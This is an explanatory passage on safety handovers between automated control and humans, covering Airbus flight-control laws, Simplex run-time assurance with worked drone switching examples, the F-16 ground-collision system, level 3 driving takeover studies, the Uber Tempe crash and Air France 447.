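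After certain failures, the A320's flight control computers switch to control laws that offer less protection. FlyByWire's *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, a guide for people who fly a simulated A320, lists what triggers each law.

| Law | When it applies | Protections |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No failure, or a single failure of a sensor, a flight control computer, or the electrical or hydraulic system | All |
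| Alternate | After certain double or triple failures | Some reduced, others lost |
| Direct | Mainly after two or three of the inertial units that measure the aircraft's motion have failed | None, and the stick moves the control surfaces in proportion |
| Mechanical backup | After the loss of all electrical power | None, and the crew use the trim wheel and rudder pedals |

Alternate law comes in two versions on some Airbus types. According to *Alternate law*, a post on a pilots' forum, the milder version keeps the limits on bank angle and load but drops low-speed protection and sometimes stall protection. In the harsher version, the stick also controls roll directly. The post lists a single air-data fault among the triggers, while FlyByWire states that an A320 stays in normal law after any single sensor failure. Both may be right, because the post covers several aircraft types, but neither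 source is an official manual.

The crew learn of the change from a warning, "ALTN LAW: PROT LOST". It doesn't show which protections are gone and which are only reduced, so they have to check a separate status page. In direct law, an amber message to trim the aircraft by hand also appears. The autopilot has probably disconnected, and FlyByWire advises pilots to take control before diagnosing the failure, so they are flying by hand before they know exactly what they have lost. Air France 447, which a later section covers, stalled in alternate law.

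The computers drop protections after a failure because a protection that acts on false data can cause an accident by itself, whereas a missing one does harm only if the aircraft also gets close to a stall. The stall protection overrides the pilot and depends on the angle-of-attack sensors. If these sensors read 15 degrees when the true angle was 3, the computers would push the nose down in an aircraft that was flying normally, and pulling back on the stick wouldn't stop them. The 737 MAX accidents, also covered later, began with software that pushed the nose down because of a false reading.

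The computers can remove a protection only if they detect that the data are bad. If ice freezes two of three sensors at the same angle, the computers reject the correct reading from the third because it disagrees with the other two, and the aircraft stays in normal law. The pilots would then have to force the aircraft out of normal law by switching off the units that supply the data.

Even before a failure, Boeing gives pilots more authority than Airbus does. Pilots of its fly-by-wire aircraft can exceed the limits in an emergency, according to Airways' *Airbus Flight Laws*. After a failure, these aircraft revert to a secondary mode that lacks the autopilot and most protections, and after further failures to a direct mode. A Boeing pilot who leaves normal mode loses warnings and resistance in the controls, while an Airbus pilot loses a hard limit.

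### A simple backup for a complicated controller

The Boeing 777 has two sets of control software. The normal controller is complex and gives the best performance in a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller is based on the control laws of the older Boeing 747, which engineers had used for more than 25 years and understood well. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, argues that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary controller can stabilise. Otherwise the secondary controller could take over too late, even if it is working correctly.

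Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, had published the general form of this idea in 2001 in a paper on using simplicity to control complexity. It became known as the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as switching between a high-performance control subsystem and a high-assurance one.

Sha illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose programmers have a fast sorting program that they can't prove correct and a slow one that they can. They let the fast program rearrange a list, but prevent it from adding, deleting or changing items. A small program then checks whether the result is in order, which takes far less work than sorting it. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or misses its deadline, the slow one sorts the list. The output is always correct, and it arrives no later than the deadline plus the time for the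 check and the slow sort. These guarantees would hold even if a person replaced the fast program.

A steering command is harder to check, because whether it was right depends on what happens next. Simplex therefore checks the state the command would lead to. If the backup could still recover from that state, the monitor allows the command, even if it is a poor one.

Engineers call this approach run-time assurance, because the evidence for safety comes partly from checks made during operation and not only from tests before it. The standards body ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, applies it to drones. It calls the complicated part the complex function, and this can be a neural network, an off-the-shelf car component or a human pilot. Around it go four parts that need proper assurance:

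- an input manager, which checks incoming data for consistency
- a safety monitor, which looks for misbehaviour
- a recovery function, which keeps the aircraft within acceptable limits
- a switch, which passes on the output that the monitor selects

The standard distinguishes the bounds that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor triggers the switch. If the aircraft crosses a bound, the whole system has failed, so the threshold has to be some distance inside the bounds.

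This arrangement lets manufacturers update the complex function after certification with little further approval work, and Hobbs and colleagues note that proving safety doesn't get harder as that function becomes more complex. But the guarantee covers only situations that both the monitor and the recovery function can handle, which ASTM calls the system's coverage. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for drones built on Simplex, assumes that the software estimating the drone's position and speed is trustworthy. If a drone's map is missing a new crane, the monitor won't stop the drone from flying into it. Zheng and colleagues find a similar gap in research on automated cars, where methods for handling physical hazards often come with formal guarantees, while methods for handling scenes the car misunderstands rely mostly on tests.

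### The switching rule

The set of recoverable states, R, contains every state from which the backup can keep the aircraft safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines R so that a system starting anywhere in it stays in it under the backup's control. A state can be safe now and still lie outside R. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 mph hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time.

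A monitor that checks every Δ seconds has to allow for whatever might happen before its next check. If x is the current state, the rule is:

> The complex controller stays in charge only if every state it could reach from x within Δ seconds is in R. Otherwise, the system switches to the backup immediately.

The rule doesn't wait for the aircraft to reach the edge of R, because by the next check it could be well past it.

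Take a drone flying straight towards a wall at 10 m/s. Its backup brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. The complex controller can accelerate at up to 4 m/s², and the monitor checks every half second. In the worst case, the drone speeds up for the whole half second:

- it covers 10 × 0.5 + ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 5.5 metres
- it reaches 12 m/s
- from that speed, the backup needs 12² / (2 × 5) = 14.4 metres to stop

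The monitor must therefore switch if the wall is less than 5.5 + 14.4 = 19.9 metres away. If the threshold were only the simple stopping distance of 10 metres, a drone 10.1 metres from the wall would pass the check. Half a second later it could be 4.6 metres away and moving at 12 m/s, and even with full braking it would hit the wall at almost 10 m/s.

More frequent checks let the monitor switch later. If it checks every tenth of a second, the drone covers at most 1.02 metres between checks and reaches 10.4 m/s, and the switching distance falls to 11.8 metres.

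Suppose the complex controller normally starts to brake 14.5 metres from the wall, at a gentle 4 m/s², and stops 2 metres short. In 1,000 approaches, it fails to brake once.

| Time between checks | Switching distance at 10 m/s | Switches in 1,000 approaches | Needless switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 19.9 metres | 1,000 | 999 |
| 0.1 seconds | 11.8 metres | 1 | 0 |

Both monitors prevent the crash, but the slow one takes over every time the drone approaches a wall, before the complex controller has started to brake. The drone therefore gets no benefit from the complex controller near walls.

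Designers can also reduce needless switches by testing the command the controller proposes rather than the worst one it could give. Suppose the drone is 16 metres away and the controller proposes to brake at 4 m/s² for the next half second. The drone would cover 4.5 metres and slow to 8 m/s, from which the backup needs 6.4 metres to stop. The total is 10.9 metres, so a monitor that checks every half second can let the command through. Hobbs and colleagues describe an algorithm of this kind that predicts the next state and then simulates the backup from there.

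The braking drone is an easy case because a formula gives R exactly. For a real aircraft, engineers usually have to use a smaller region that they can prove safe, which causes more needless switches. They can instead simulate the backup during the flight, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that such a prediction becomes more sensitive to noise the further ahead it extends. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still identifies describing R as the main constraint on a safe switching logic.

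The monitor also needs a rule for switching back. Suppose the faulty drone starts braking from 10 m/s when it is 11.8 metres from the wall. After 0.2 seconds it is 9.9 metres away at 9 m/s, and the switching distance at that speed is 9.8 metres. If the monitor then returned control to the faulty controller, the drone would accelerate and the monitor would have to switch again. The drone would stay safe, but it would alternate between accelerating and braking several times a second. Desai and colleagues return control only from a smaller, safer region. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) keeps the backup in control for a minimum time so that the vehicle can settle.

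### A fallback that pilots must not want to switch off

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. During the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the F-16 recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force had fitted the system to its F-16s less than two years earlier.

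Hobbs and colleagues treat the system as an example of run-time assurance in which the complex controller is a human. The system predicts the path the aircraft would take if the recovery started now, compares it with a terrain map, and takes over when that path gets too close to the ground. The recovery is always the same roll and 5g pull, because engineers can verify a fixed maneuver in advance and pilots know what to expect.

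The system's requirements are, in order, to do no harm, to avoid interfering, and to prevent collisions. It must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow for the maneuver, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. A faulty navigation unit could otherwise make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. An Airbus drops its stall protection for the same reason.

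Pilots also had to accept the system. During development, one of them thought a single false fly-up, a recovery when no collision was coming, would probably make pilots turn it off. To find out how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. They measured the margin as time available, which is zero when the recovery would just scrape the ground. From the results, they set a limit of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts with less time available is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

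The recovery has to start by the moment the switching rule sets, but not so early that it interrupts the way pilots normally fly. The student's F-16 was falling at more than 900 feet per second, so a margin of 5 seconds instead of 1.5 would have started its recovery at least 3,000 feet higher. The longer margin would have done no harm in his case, but in ordinary low-level flying it would trigger recoveries that pilots don't want.

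A cautious threshold can then lead to more deaths. In an invented example, a cautious version would prevent 99 in 100 crashes and one that intervenes later would prevent 95 in 100, as long as the pilot leaves the system on. If just over 4 in 100 of the pilots about to crash have switched off the cautious version because it annoyed them, it saves fewer people than the later one. The designers therefore gave pilots a second setting with smaller safety buffers for low flying, and they kept the off switch, which helped pilots trust the system.

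### When a drone loses its link

The F-16 pilot regained consciousness and could fly home, but a remotely piloted drone that loses its radio link has nobody to hand control back to until the link returns. Its operator therefore chooses a procedure before the flight, usually to return to the launch point, loiter (circle or hover in place), or land.

| Preset action | What must be true | How it can fail |
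|---|---|---|
| Return | The route is clear and the battery or fuel will last | The drone hits an obstacle or comes down short of home |
| Loiter | The link will come back, and no other aircraft needs the space | The drone uses up its reserves while it waits |
| Land | The ground below is clear and suitable | The drone comes down on a road, in water or among people |

The switching rule applies here too, because the drone has to start the procedure while it can still finish it. Suppose a drone flies at 15 m/s through the air, has 20 minutes of battery, and sets out with a tailwind of 8 m/s. It covers the ground at 23 m/s on the way out but only 7 m/s on the way back. If the link fails 7 kilometres out, the drone has used about 5 minutes of battery and needs almost 17 more to get home, so it comes down about 730 metres short. The furthest point from which it can return is 6.4 kilometres out.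 Beyond that, returning is no longer a fallback, even though the battery is still about three-quarters full. The surveillance drone in Desai and colleagues' test case has a separate monitor that abandons the mission when the battery gets low and lands the drone safely.

A preset action can also make things worse when the lost link isn't the real problem. In April 2006 a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the pilot's console had locked up, and he moved control to a second console without following the checklist. A lever on that console was set to cut off the fuel, so the engine stopped and the drone began to descend. The pilot didn't know why. He shut down the ground station to make the drone begin its lost-link procedure and fly a preset route while he worked out what was wrong. Without an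 engine the drone kept descending, and soon it was too low for the radio signal to reach it.

The procedure was designed for a drone that could hold its altitude. It might have been a good response to a failed console, but starting it cut the drone off from the only people who could have restored its fuel. In ASTM's terms, the recovery function did not cover a stopped engine, and nothing checked for one before the switch.

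### When the pilot can no longer fly

Emergency autoland, by contrast, is for when the pilot can no longer fly but the aircraft still works. The avionics maker Garmin introduced its Autoland system in 2019. It can take over the controls, choose an airport, announce the emergency to air traffic control and land. The FAA certified it on three types of light aircraft in 2020, and King Air Magazine reports that more than 1,700 aircraft now have it. Autoland chooses the airport during the emergency, whereas a drone's operator chooses the lost-link action before take-off. It also differs in purpose from the fail-operational landing systems described earlier, which finish a landing that the crew have planned and are watching.

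Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air B200 at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Early reports, including AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, said the pilot had become incapacitated. The FAA, quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), said only that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that the system "was activated".

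The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, then corrected the story. Two pilots were on board without passengers when the cabin suddenly lost pressure as they climbed through 23,000 feet. They put on oxygen masks, as procedures required. According to Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025), a separate emergency descent mode came on automatically, and the pilots then let Autoland continue. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* adds that they chose to monitor the system instead of disengaging it because flying conditions were complex.

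AVweb has since added a note that the activation was a "conscious crew decision", while Flying reports that the system activated by itself. Both can be true if the crew decided to leave the system on, as heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* describes. All the later accounts agree that the pilots were conscious, but they rely largely on the operator's statements for this.

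If the system did start by itself, it took over from two pilots who could still fly, so by the standard of the F-16 system it may have been a false alarm. It did no harm because the pilots could switch it off, and they found it useful. We can't learn from an activation like this how reliably the system detects a pilot who has collapsed, which is the emergency it was built for.

The landing was a better test, since the system had to bring down an aircraft after a real failure, without a designated safety pilot. But the damage didn't affect the aircraft's ability to fly. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reports that a crew flew it on to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, low enough for pilots to manage without a pressurised cabin. A single success is also weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed in one emergency out of five would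 still have an 80% chance of getting the first one right.

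## Handing control back to drivers

The two pilots of the King Air were awake and watching when they let Autoland continue. The driver of a level 3 car may be reading when the car signals for a takeover. The driver then has to look back at the road and take the wheel, understand what the traffic is doing, and control the car smoothly again.

Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, timed the first two separately. They put 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator that showed a German motorway, at 120 km/h. One group drove by hand and another watched while the car drove itself. The other two groups read articles or played Tetris on a tablet. The researchers chose Tetris because it is hard to stop playing. The table shows the time within which 90% of the most distracted drivers completed each step.

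| Step | Seconds after the takeover request |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3 to 4 |
| Had hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6 to 7 |
| Switched off the automation | 7 to 8 |
| Checked a mirror and the speedometer | 12 to 15 |

Some of these people were therefore driving the car before they knew what was behind it. Grasping the wheel takes about the same time on an empty road as on a crowded one, but understanding the traffic takes longer when there is more of it. A glance in the mirror shows where another car is, but judging how fast it is approaching takes a longer look. In one experiment that Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) review in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, young drivers with nothing else to do first braked or steered after 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in dense traffic.

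Smooth control takes drivers the longest to regain. Steering is a series of small corrections, each based on how the car responded to the last, and a driver who has just taken over has no recent corrections to go on. In *Transition to manual*, a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), the automation switched off either at regular intervals or according to how long the driver had been looking away. Drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control, and their steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle at 70 mph, according to *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, a University of the West of England report. At that speed, a car travels more than a kilometre in 35 seconds. The automation gave no warning before it switched off, which probably made drivers slower to resume control.

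### Five seconds or seven

The best-known experiment on warning time is Gold, Damböck and colleagues' *Take over!* (2013). In a BMW simulator, 32 of the company's employees rode in a self-driving car at 120 km/h while doing a distracting visual task. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved aside, revealing a crash that blocked the lane, and the car signalled the driver to take over. At that point, half the drivers had 5 seconds before they would hit the wreck, and half had 7. A separate group drove manually and came upon the same crash.

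| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking, on average | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering, on average | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Maximum acceleration after automated driving | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Maximum acceleration when driving by hand | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers given 7 seconds instead of 5 took about one second longer to act, which left them about one more second for the maneuver. Fewer of them braked, and more steered calmly around the wreck. Two people in the 5-second group swerved onto the hard shoulder.

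Few drivers in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lane. The next lane was empty, but if a car had been in their blind spot, they could have hit it. Even with 7 seconds to take over, drivers who had been distracted swerved or braked about three times as hard as people who had been driving the whole time.

Seven seconds has since become a common warning time in experiments. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, suggests that this study and one other inspired the choice. The evidence for seven seconds is weak. In this study, only 13 people in the 7-second group remained in the analysis, and the difference in acceleration between the two warning times was not statistically significant.

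### Takeovers without a hurry

Most handovers needn't be emergencies. A motorway exit is planned well in advance, so the car can ask the driver early to take over. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers take to resume control when nothing is about to go wrong. In a simulator at 70 mph, 26 drivers either monitored the road or read a magazine, and a recorded voice occasionally asked them to take over.

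The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who were monitoring and 6.1 for those who were reading. Times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), which urged designers to plan for the full range, not only the average.

The slowest times may overstate the danger, because drivers have no reason to hurry when there is no hazard in sight. But the task was also easier than in real life. The car prompted drivers to switch between manual and automated driving every 30 to 45 seconds, so they practised about a dozen takeovers and never went long without driving. Someone whose car prompts a takeover once a month, after an hour of films, has had no such practice.

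A longer warning seems to produce better driving. *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, a simulator study of 16 people taking back control at the end of a traffic jam, compared 5 seconds of notice with 50. With 50 seconds, drivers controlled their speed better and knew more about the traffic around them.

### What 129 studies add up to

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. The average takeover time across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. They compared conditions within the same study to show what makes a driver faster or slower.

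| Difference between conditions | Effect on the average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer warning | 1.35 s slower |
| Device held in the hand | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each.

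The first row reflects what drivers choose to do as well as what they can do. Drivers given more time to take over use some of it to check mirrors or adjust their seat. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, they took over after 19.8 seconds on average. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign of danger, and Zhang and colleagues advise designers not to treat it as a goal.

Designers cannot base a safe warning time on the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, because the average hides the slowest drivers, who are the ones who crash. Some studies also left out people who never responded, which makes the average too low. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues expect simulators to show correctly what slows people down, but not by how many seconds, and they decline to recommend a warning time.

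Liang and colleagues calculate that the 1,143 takeovers four manufacturers reported on real roads took about 1.1 seconds on average. That is less than half the figure from the simulators, but manufacturers' figures of this kind come from test drivers whose job is to watch the road, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a customer watching a film would take over.

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found that no fixed warning time suits everyone. In their sample of 11 experiments, the recommended warning ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of the 11, researchers recommended the longest warning they had tried or a longer one, so the advice may partly reflect what they chose to test.

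They propose that the car predict how long this driver will need in this traffic and add a buffer. In ten of those experiments, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended warning left them another 6. With that 6-second buffer, a driver expected to need 4 seconds would get 10 seconds' warning, and one using a tablet in heavy traffic and expected to need 8 would get 14. They also warn that a needlessly early request can look like a false alarm, which drivers may ignore. However, older people in one study preferred 45 seconds' warning to 15.

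The prediction is the weak point. Sensors in the wheel and pedals reliably detect whether a driver is physically ready, but eye-tracking cameras work less well in poor light or when something blocks their view, and methods for measuring what a driver is thinking about are still experimental. The car also has to detect the problem 14 seconds ahead, which it can do for an exit on its map but often not for a crash round a bend.

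### Ten seconds at motorway speed

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021 for level 3 lane-keeping systems, requires the car to keep driving for at least 10 seconds after a takeover request before it begins a minimal risk maneuver, unless there is a severe failure. That is longer than the warnings in most of these experiments, but some distracted drivers in Kuehn and colleagues' study needed more than 10 seconds to check their mirrors and speed. The simulated car in that study stopped by itself if nobody took over within 10 seconds, which happened with some drivers.

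At 70 mph a car travels 31.3 metres per second. The table uses that speed for both the drivers Eriksson and Stanton studied and the UN rule, and assumes that the car brakes at 4 m/s² once the wait for the driver is over.

| Event | Seconds after the request | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest driver takes over | 1.9 | 59 m |
| Median driver takes over, monitoring | 4.6 | 144 m |
| Median driver takes over, reading | 6.1 | 191 m |
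| Car starts to stop by itself | 10 | 313 m |
| Car is stationary | 17.8 | 435 m |
| Slowest driver takes over | 25.7 | 804 m, if the car had kept going |

The median drivers take over with seconds to spare. By the time the slowest took over, the car would have been standing on a motorway for almost 8 seconds, probably in a traffic lane. Real drivers should be quicker, because the UN rule also requires the car to intensify its warning within 4 seconds, which the simulator did not do. But a driver who is asleep or ill could easily take as long.

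These numbers are also why the first level 3 systems worked only in traffic jams. To give 10 seconds' notice of something at 60 km/h, the car has to detect it 167 metres ahead. At 130 km/h it needs 361 metres.

### A human fallback that nobody warned

In all these experiments the car detected that it needed help. In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation found that the car's designers had relied on a person to step in without arranging for the car to alert that person.

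The car was a Volvo with Uber's own driving system and one operator behind the wheel. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was doing about 44 mph. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. Its design also didn't account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

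The software predicted the collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then delay hard braking for one second, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could step in. It did not alert the operator during that second. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, as the car began to slow gently. The operator, who had been looking down towards a phone for most of the last six seconds, took the wheel an instant before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked after the impact.

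Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its computers were driving. It told investigators that it had disabled emergency maneuvers to avoid erratic behaviour, since braking hard for a plastic bag is dangerous too. The designers of the F-16's ground-collision system also had to limit false alarms, but they kept the recovery automatic, whereas Uber left it to the human.

A rough calculation shows that an alarm would have given the operator little chance of preventing the crash. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the software recognised the danger, it would have hit Herzberg at about 15 mph instead of 39. If the software had only sounded an alarm then, the car would have reached her before a typical distracted driver touched the brake. Gold and colleagues' fastest group took 2.06 seconds, and stopping from 43 mph takes another 26 metres, so an alarm would have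 had to sound at least 3.4 seconds before the car reached her. At that point the software had not yet identified a hazard, and an alarm for every object it couldn't classify would have sounded constantly.

The design therefore worked only if the operator watched the road constantly. The Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and cited Uber's weak oversight of its operators and its failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors did not charge Uber.

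### The case for level 3

Supporters of level 3 can answer much of this, because a level 3 car is supposed to have three protections that Uber's operator lacked.

One way to hand control back is to warn the driver well in advance. Eriksson points out that satellite navigation can already announce roadworks, so there is no benefit in giving drivers short notice of them.

Regulation 157 requires the car to monitor the driver, checking that they are in the seat, belted and responsive, for example by looking for blinks or deliberate head movements. If it finds too few signs of responsiveness over 30 seconds, it warns the driver and then asks them to take over. This can catch a driver who has fallen asleep, but one absorbed in a film will pass, because the system is meant to let drivers look away from the road.

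Driver monitoring also requires deciding what drivers may do while the car drives itself. Zhang and colleagues want to ban handheld devices where a takeover could be urgent. But in early results from Kuehn and colleagues' follow-up study, drivers with nothing to do could not stay alert through long stretches of automated driving, even when they had slept well. A film on a screen fixed to the dashboard may be the best compromise, since it gives drivers something to do and, unlike a phone, leaves their hands free to take over quickly.

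If the driver doesn't respond, the last protection is for the car to stop itself. SAE International's definition of level 3 doesn't require this, though Japan does, as Karakaya (2024) notes in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*. The stop can also lead to a second, worse handover. In Karakaya's four studies, drivers often preferred a different maneuver from the one the car had chosen, and this was the main reason they intervened while it was stopping. For example, a driver who would rather stop on the shoulder might turn the wheel while the car is slowing in its lane. That driver would be changing lanes within seconds of looking up, when the drivers studied by Gold and colleagues rarely checked their blind spot.

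Karakaya tested blocking such interventions and using a head-up display to help the driver decide. He concludes that carmakers can reduce the collision risk under certain conditions, for instance by basing the help on traffic in the neighbouring lanes. SAE International allows level 4 and 5 cars to block the driver altogether where this lowers the risk of a crash, but a level 3 car depends on the driver being able to take over.

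Together these protections make a good case for planned handovers, but they help much less when the car misreads the road and doesn't detect the error. Kuehn and colleagues gave their simulated car perfect detection, which no car on sale can guarantee. They list it among the prerequisites for a safe takeover, along with a system that keeps driving until the driver has clearly taken over.

Carmakers have sold few level 3 cars. Honda began with 100 in Japan in 2021, for use in traffic jams. Mercedes-Benz followed in Germany in 2022 with Drive Pilot, whose speed limit was first 60 km/h and later 95 km/h. BMW followed in 2024. In January 2026 Mercedes confirmed that its revised S-Class would come without Drive Pilot, after weak demand and high costs. China had approved its first two level 3 models a month earlier, but only for use by selected operators on designated roads. A 2023 McKinsey forecast,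 cited by Karakaya, predicted that cars at level 3 or above would make up 4 to 20% of new sales by 2030. Even 4% now looks hard to reach through sales to private buyers.

Mercedes has turned to a level 2 system that works in more places, including city streets, and gives the driver much the same job as Uber's operator had. In Kuehn and colleagues' experiment, after drives of about five minutes, people who only had to watch while the car drove reacted more slowly than people driving by hand.

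## Handing control back to pilots

A driver who is slow to take over from a car may be unprepared, since few motorists train for it. Airline pilots should be much better at this, because they learn to fly by hand, practise emergencies in simulators, and sit at the controls with the job of watching the automation. If handovers failed only because people were unprepared, handing over to pilots would be reliable.

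Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gives reasons to doubt this. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants but took some examples from the flight deck.

### Why automation makes taking over harder

Her argument runs as follows:

1. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore gets an arbitrary set of tasks, including the ones that were too hard to automate.
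2. The operator has to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong.
3. People are bad at watching. Even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm has to do the watching, and someone still has to notice if the alarm fails.
4. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Operators who are out of practice overcorrect, and then can't tell whether the system is misbehaving because of the fault or because of what they just did.
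5. Taking over also requires knowledge. People recall how a system works more easily if they use that knowledge often, and they need time to learn what it is doing now. Some plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process.
6. A takeover usually happens because something is wrong. The operator then needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload, but is likely to have less skill and a heavier workload.

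Bainbridge concludes that automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone already in control could do well. The most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

Bainbridge doesn't claim that manual control would be safer overall, and her remedies depend on how much time there is. If a process is easy and cheap to shut down, the automation should shut it down, but an aircraft in the air has to be stabilised instead. When a failure leaves only a few seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response. With a little more time, operators can use responses they have practised until they no longer need to think about them, and diagnose the fault afterwards.

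### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French accident investigation authority, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

The aircraft measured its airspeed with three Pitot probes, tubes that point into the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked them as the plane cruised at 35,000 feet through the edge of a storm system. The captain had left for his rest break about eight minutes earlier. One co-pilot, with 2,936 flying hours, was at the controls, and the other, with 6,547, was monitoring.

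| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The flight controls drop to alternate law, without stall protection. The aircraft rolls to the right, and the pilot flying takes over and pulls the nose up |
| 5 and 8 | The stall warning sounds twice, for less than a second each time |
| 11 | The monitoring pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 18 | The aircraft is climbing at 6,000 feet per minute |
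| 31 | The airspeed on the left display is correct again |
| 45 | The monitoring pilot starts calling the captain |
| 46 | The stall warning starts again and lasts 54 seconds. The pilot flying sets full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up |
| About 61 | All three airspeed displays agree. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet |
| 97 | The captain returns |
| 100 | The stall warning stops. The aircraft is at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet per minute |
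| About 132 | The pilot flying pushes the nose down, and the warning starts again |
| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The pilot flying said "I have the controls" almost as soon as the autopilot disconnected. By the standards of the driving experiments, that would have been an excellent takeover time, but 46 seconds later the aircraft was about to stall.

The climb slowed the aircraft. An aircraft travelling at 240 metres per second that climbs 3,000 feet on momentum alone slows to about 200, and drag slows it further. As the aircraft slowed, it needed a higher angle of attack to stay up, until the wing stalled. Recovering required pushing the nose down to regain speed.

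The stall warning made this harder to work out. The warning depends on the angle of attack, and the computers reject angle-of-attack readings when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots. The aircraft stalled so deeply that the measured speed fell below that limit, and the warning stopped. When the pilot pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped again. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning could conclude that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

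### What was missing, information or skill

The crew lacked information from the start. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but did not display this to the pilots. The pilots saw only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change to alternate law. The messages included a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the pilots worry about flying too fast. Neither pilot could easily see what the other was doing with his sidestick. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds, and may have made the stall warning harder to notice.

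The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show pilots where to point the nose, disappeared and reappeared several times. When the long stall warning began, the bars indicated that the nose should go slightly up. The crew never started Air France's procedure for unreliable airspeed, which required them to switch the flight director off.

The initial climb was a failure of skill. The BEA simulated the first 50 seconds without the pilot's inputs, and found that the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left while its pitch and altitude barely changed. The pilot needed to make small corrections to keep the wings level and leave the nose where it was. Neither co-pilot had trained at high altitude in flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed. They had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier, but without the many messages they saw that night.

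After about a minute, the airspeeds were correct and the stall warning was sounding, so the crew had more of the information they needed. They still didn't recognise the stall. Their training had linked shaking of the aircraft with both stalling and flying too fast, but in an A330 this shaking occurs only near a stall.

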